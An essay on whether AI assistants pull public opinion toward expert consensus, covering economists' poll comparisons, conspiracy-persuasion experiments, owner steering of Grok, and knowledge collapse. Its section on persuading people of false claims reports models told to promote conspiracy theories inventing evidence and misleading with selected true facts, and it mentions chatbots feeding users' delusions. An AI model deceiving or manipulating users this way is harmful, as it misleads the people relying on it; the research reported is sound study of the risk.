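The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, divides communication technologies into diverging ones, which make people's views of the world less alike, and converging ones, which make them more alike. Printing was diverging, because readers could compare contradictory texts. American television news was converging, because in the mid-1960s 90 per cent of the sets in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts. Matthews thinks social media is diverging and LLMs are converging.

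Matthews's main example is Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. After an immigration officer shot and killed a woman in her car in Minneapolis, users of Musk's social network X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the officer over. Grok answered that she had not, which annoyed many of the conservatives reading the exchange. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. He expects such agreement because their developers train them in similar ways on much the same text.

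The philosopher Dan Williams developed the argument in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to that essay. In passages quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts and editors to everyone else, and that LLMs shift it back. An assistant can answer a sceptic's own doubts for as long as she likes, without the condescension that people resent in experts. Its developer also has a commercial reason to keep it accurate, because a company that sells expert-level intelligence will lose customers, and may face lawsuits, if its product spreads falsehoods.

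The commercial incentive for accuracy is weaker than it looks, because accuracy wins customers only if they can recognise it. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Businesses that test a model before buying it put more pressure on developers to be accurate than someone asking about vaccines at home does.

### Expert conclusions without the power to contest them

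Even if Williams is right, the public would gain experts' conclusions without gaining much ability to judge or correct them. After Chernobyl, for example, scientists' reports left out something that Cumbrian sheep farmers knew, and an assistant trained on those reports would have repeated the omission to any farmer who asked.

The economist Lionel Page expects a larger shift of power to the public. In *Power to the laypeople!* (2026), he argues that experts enjoy "intellectual market power" because outsiders can't easily compare their claims with anyone else's. In 2020, the French scientist Didier Raoult promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 based on small, badly designed studies, and relied on his status to dismiss critics. Page asked ChatGPT about the drug and got a clear answer in plain English. In *AI and democracy* (2026), he extends the idea to politicians,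 arguing that citizens could compare a politician's claims with the evidence and with that politician's past statements.

This helps with Goldman's problem of the novice facing two experts, because the assistant can report what the other experts think. But Page asked his question years after researchers had tested the drug. In March 2020, when people needed the answer, an assistant would have had far less to report. The assistant also helps a layperson challenge one expert mainly by telling her what most of the others believe, so it is much less helpful to someone who thinks the whole profession has missed something.

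*Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues that using AI against misinformation could damage the web of human intermediaries who dispute claims in public, and that this web may regulate information better than a centralised system does. If people settle arguments by asking Grok, fewer of them may learn how to argue the point themselves.

### How closely models follow economists

Economics offers a good test of whether models pass on expert opinion, because leading economists have voted on hundreds of statements since 2011 in polls run by the Clark Center for Global Markets. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) put 885 of these statements to 15 models and compared the replies with 45,983 responses from 179 economists. Depending on the model, the reply matched the economists' most common answer 45 to 65 per cent of the time and was within one step of it 78 to 97 per cent of the time.

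The second range is less impressive than it sounds, because the scale has only five steps. "Agree" is within one step of both "strongly agree" and "uncertain", and these three made up 82 per cent of the opinions that economists expressed. A program that replied "agree" to everything would therefore have been close to most of them. The models did rely on that answer a good deal:

| Answer | Economists | Models |
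|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | Not offered |

Models made larger errors when the economists disagreed or were unsure. They also did worse on recent questions, but about three quarters of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how divided the economists were. New questions seem to be hard for models mainly when economists haven't settled them.

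Users got little warning of this from the models' stated confidence, which averaged 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists. Grok 4.1's was 8.4, although it had the lowest match rate. Someone who asks about a disputed policy could therefore hear one camp's view without learning that there is another. The test probably exaggerates the danger, since it made each model pick one answer and explain it in a sentence or two, while an ordinary reply has room to describe both camps.

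The models also had a political lean, with 13 of the 15 agreeing more readily with market-oriented economists than with those who favour intervention. But Page accepts that LLMs can lean left on economic questions. Both claims may be right, because an answer can be to the left of the average voter and still closer to market-oriented economists than to interventionist ones.

Gürdal and Torul measured agreement with the majority view among economists, which can be wrong. Questions that call for a value judgement, such as how much inequality is acceptable, may have no correct answer.

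### When everyone consults the same few models

Widely shared errors have often gone uncorrected. Matthews notes that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the American South. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) adds that the same broadcast system, which relied heavily on officials, helped the government wage the Vietnam War. Williams concedes, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that LLMs might reduce the diversity of views in society.

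Suppose a city has 1,000 advisers, each of whom is wrong on one question in ten, independently of the others. On any question, about 100 advisers are wrong and the other 900 can contradict them. If everyone switches to a single assistant that is wrong on one question in 20, the number of wrong answers halves. But when the assistant is wrong, everyone gets the same wrong answer, and nobody who asks around will hear a different one.

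The city is better off with the assistant for eviction deadlines, because what matters is how many tenants get the right date. On open questions in medicine or economics, the loss of disagreement could be more serious, because people discover errors by noticing that somebody competent disagrees. The extent to which real models share errors has to be measured. Those in the economists' test differed by nearly 20 percentage points in how often they matched the majority, so assistants do not yet all give the public the same answers, although most people consult only one.

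### Whether assistants change minds

Models' answers can match expert opinion without persuading anyone. John Burn-Murdoch reported in the *Financial Times* article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that all the leading chatbots nudge people away from extreme political positions. According to Hvylya, the chatbots discussed 61 topics with simulated users, half of whom had political views modelled on those of real Americans. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis questionable at best. The analysis's largest weakness is that no real people took part, so it can show which way chatbots push users but not whether people change their views.

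Experiments on conspiracy theories have involved real people and found large effects. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 then argued with each person about it. Belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 0–100 scale. To find out why it fell, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

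| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants hear that it is a debate | 11.9 |
| AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| AI's replies are half as long | 13.8 |
| AI uses no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so the other features may still matter somewhat. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, a conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message lowered it by 11.8, while a chat on an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, lowered it by 1.4.

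These results support Williams's claim that an assistant persuades by having relevant facts ready for any doubt a person raises. They give less support to his claim about good manners, because presenting the exchange as a debate made no clear difference. However, the AI may have been just as polite in the debate. Costello and colleagues suggest that people could do as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence, but few people know enough about both the moon landing and the Kennedy assassination to do that.

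Most believers still believed afterwards. In the second experiment, 23 per cent of those who started above the midpoint ended below it. Outside an experiment, believers have to bring up the theory themselves, perhaps with an assistant inclined to agree with them. Language Log counters the optimistic view with a report on "AI psychosis", in which chatbots appear to feed users' delusions. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because most people follow little political news and lasting changes in opinion are hard to produce on a large scale. Luettgau and colleagues' study also suggests a modest effect, since people who researched politics with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine.

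### Persuading people of false claims

If facts persuade people, false claims that look like facts might persuade them too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100, for six versions.

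| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, as sold | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Truth had no consistent advantage on average. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, and in the first two experiments people found the misleading version's arguments stronger than the debunking version's. The last three models were explicitly allowed to invent evidence, and did. About 41 per cent of Claude's claims in favour of the theories were false, as were 89 per cent of Gemini's.

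GPT-5.2, by contrast, complied with the instruction to promote a theory only about a fifth of the time. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to mislead by roughly two thirds. The remaining third is harder to prevent, because a model can mislead with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would find no errors.

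Two other findings are more encouraging. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief dropped below its starting level, although the correction was immediate and hard to miss. People were also more careful in public than in private. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a conversation that debunked it, and rose by less than 9 points with any model after one that promoted it. The researchers used mock posts because they could not ethically have people spread conspiracy theories.

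The figures show that how far an assistant spreads expert opinion depends a good deal on what its developer, or whoever writes its instructions, wants it to do. The participants were undecided, so the figures don't show that an assistant could persuade a firm sceptic.

### What owners can change

Roper objects that the public has only swapped newspaper owners for AI company owners, who in his view have even less interest in challenging power. Whoever runs an assistant can steer its answers without retraining the model, as Collins and colleagues did when they made one that advocated fringe physics.

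In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. People noticed at once because the remarks were out of place. If an assistant slightly favoured one insurer, or habitually mentioned the costs of a government policy before its benefits, the bias could go unnoticed for years.

Musk has also set up Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that Grok writes, as a rival to Wikipedia. Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025) argues that Grokipedia blurs established knowledge into "one opaque voice". Readers who doubt a Wikipedia article can look up who changed it and what other editors objected to, but an assistant's answer has no such public history.

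Matthews's example suggests that owners have less control than this implies, since Grok contradicted the side Musk's followers had taken. The economists' test suggests the opposite. Grok 4 matched the majority's answer 59 per cent of the time, and its successor, Grok 4.1, only 45 per cent. Gürdal and Torul think the likely reason is changes in how xAI adjusted the model after its basic training. They have no evidence that anyone intended the drop, but it shows how much one release can alter the advice millions of people get.

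Competition limits what owners can do only if users compare assistants, and most don't. Independent researchers who ask every new release the same disputed questions, as Gürdal and Torul did, would detect a sudden shift in answers more reliably than users could.

### A technology for reusing what people have written

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, 2025) compares LLMs with markets and bureaucracies rather than with individual experts. A price or a national income figure condenses the knowledge and choices of many people and discards most of the detail. It is useful because it is so simple, and people change their behaviour in response to it. Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, likens this kind of summary to a compressed photograph.

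On this view, an assistant lets people reuse what others have written. This fits most of the questions in earlier sections, because a model's information about eviction, for example, comes only from what people have recorded. It fits mathematics less well, because a model can produce a new proof and a computer can check it without human input. But a model cannot work out by reasoning alone which form a local office actually requires, or that a drug has begun to cause rashes in a particular town. Somebody has to notice such things and write them down, and assistants may give people fewer reasons to do so.

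### If people stop writing

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. The study compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Experienced users cut back about as much as newcomers, and other users' ratings of the posts did not change significantly. This suggests that the site lost more than repetitive beginners' questions, whose loss would have done little harm.

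Wikipedia has lost readers too. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported that human visits had fallen by roughly 8 per cent in a year, and named AI answers and social media as causes. Because Wikipedia recruits its volunteers and donors from its readers, fewer visits could eventually mean fewer articles. News sites depend on visits more directly, because they sell advertising and subscriptions. Pew's finding that people click a search result about half as often when Google shows an AI summary is therefore bad for publishers' revenue.

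If people posted far fewer solutions, rare knowledge, which models already handle worst, would probably disappear before common knowledge. Suppose 20 people a year meet a problem that nobody has described, and each has a 10 per cent chance of posting the solution. The chance that at least one of them posts it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If people lose the habit of posting and each person's chance falls to 2 per cent, the overall chance drops to 33 per cent. If 200 people a year met the problem, then at that same 2 per cent, the overall chance would still be 98 per cent.

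Peterson (2024) models a similar process in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*. People in his model can learn from the full range of what is known, or more cheaply from an AI that offers only the middle of that range. In the standard version, making the AI 20 per cent cheaper leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. The number depends on the values Peterson chose, so it is not a forecast. The result also requires that the AI leaves out unusual knowledge, which retrieval can partly remedy, and that people don't see the value of that knowledge clearly enough to pay extra to find it.

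Another danger is "model collapse", which can occur when models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that rare content vanishes first and later models get steadily worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this happens when machine-written text replaces the original data, but that errors stay within a limit if developers add machine-written text to the human text they already have. Keeping the older text helps preserve existing knowledge, but it doesn't provide information about later events, such as new laws.

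AI developers have reasons to maintain the supply of new knowledge. They can pay publishers and websites for their text, and some already do. They can also learn from users' conversations with assistants. When a programmer tells an assistant that its first suggestion failed and the second worked, she provides much the same information as a post on Stack Overflow would. Assistants also make writing easier for people who know something useful but find it hard to put into words.

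A conversation with an AI assistant belongs to one company, so other developers can't learn from it, and other users can't point out that a fix works only on older machines. AI companies' payments for content tend to go to large publishers with lawyers, and seldom to the volunteer who explains a county's eviction forms on a tenants' forum. If the county changes those forms, the first tenants to notice may tell only their assistants.
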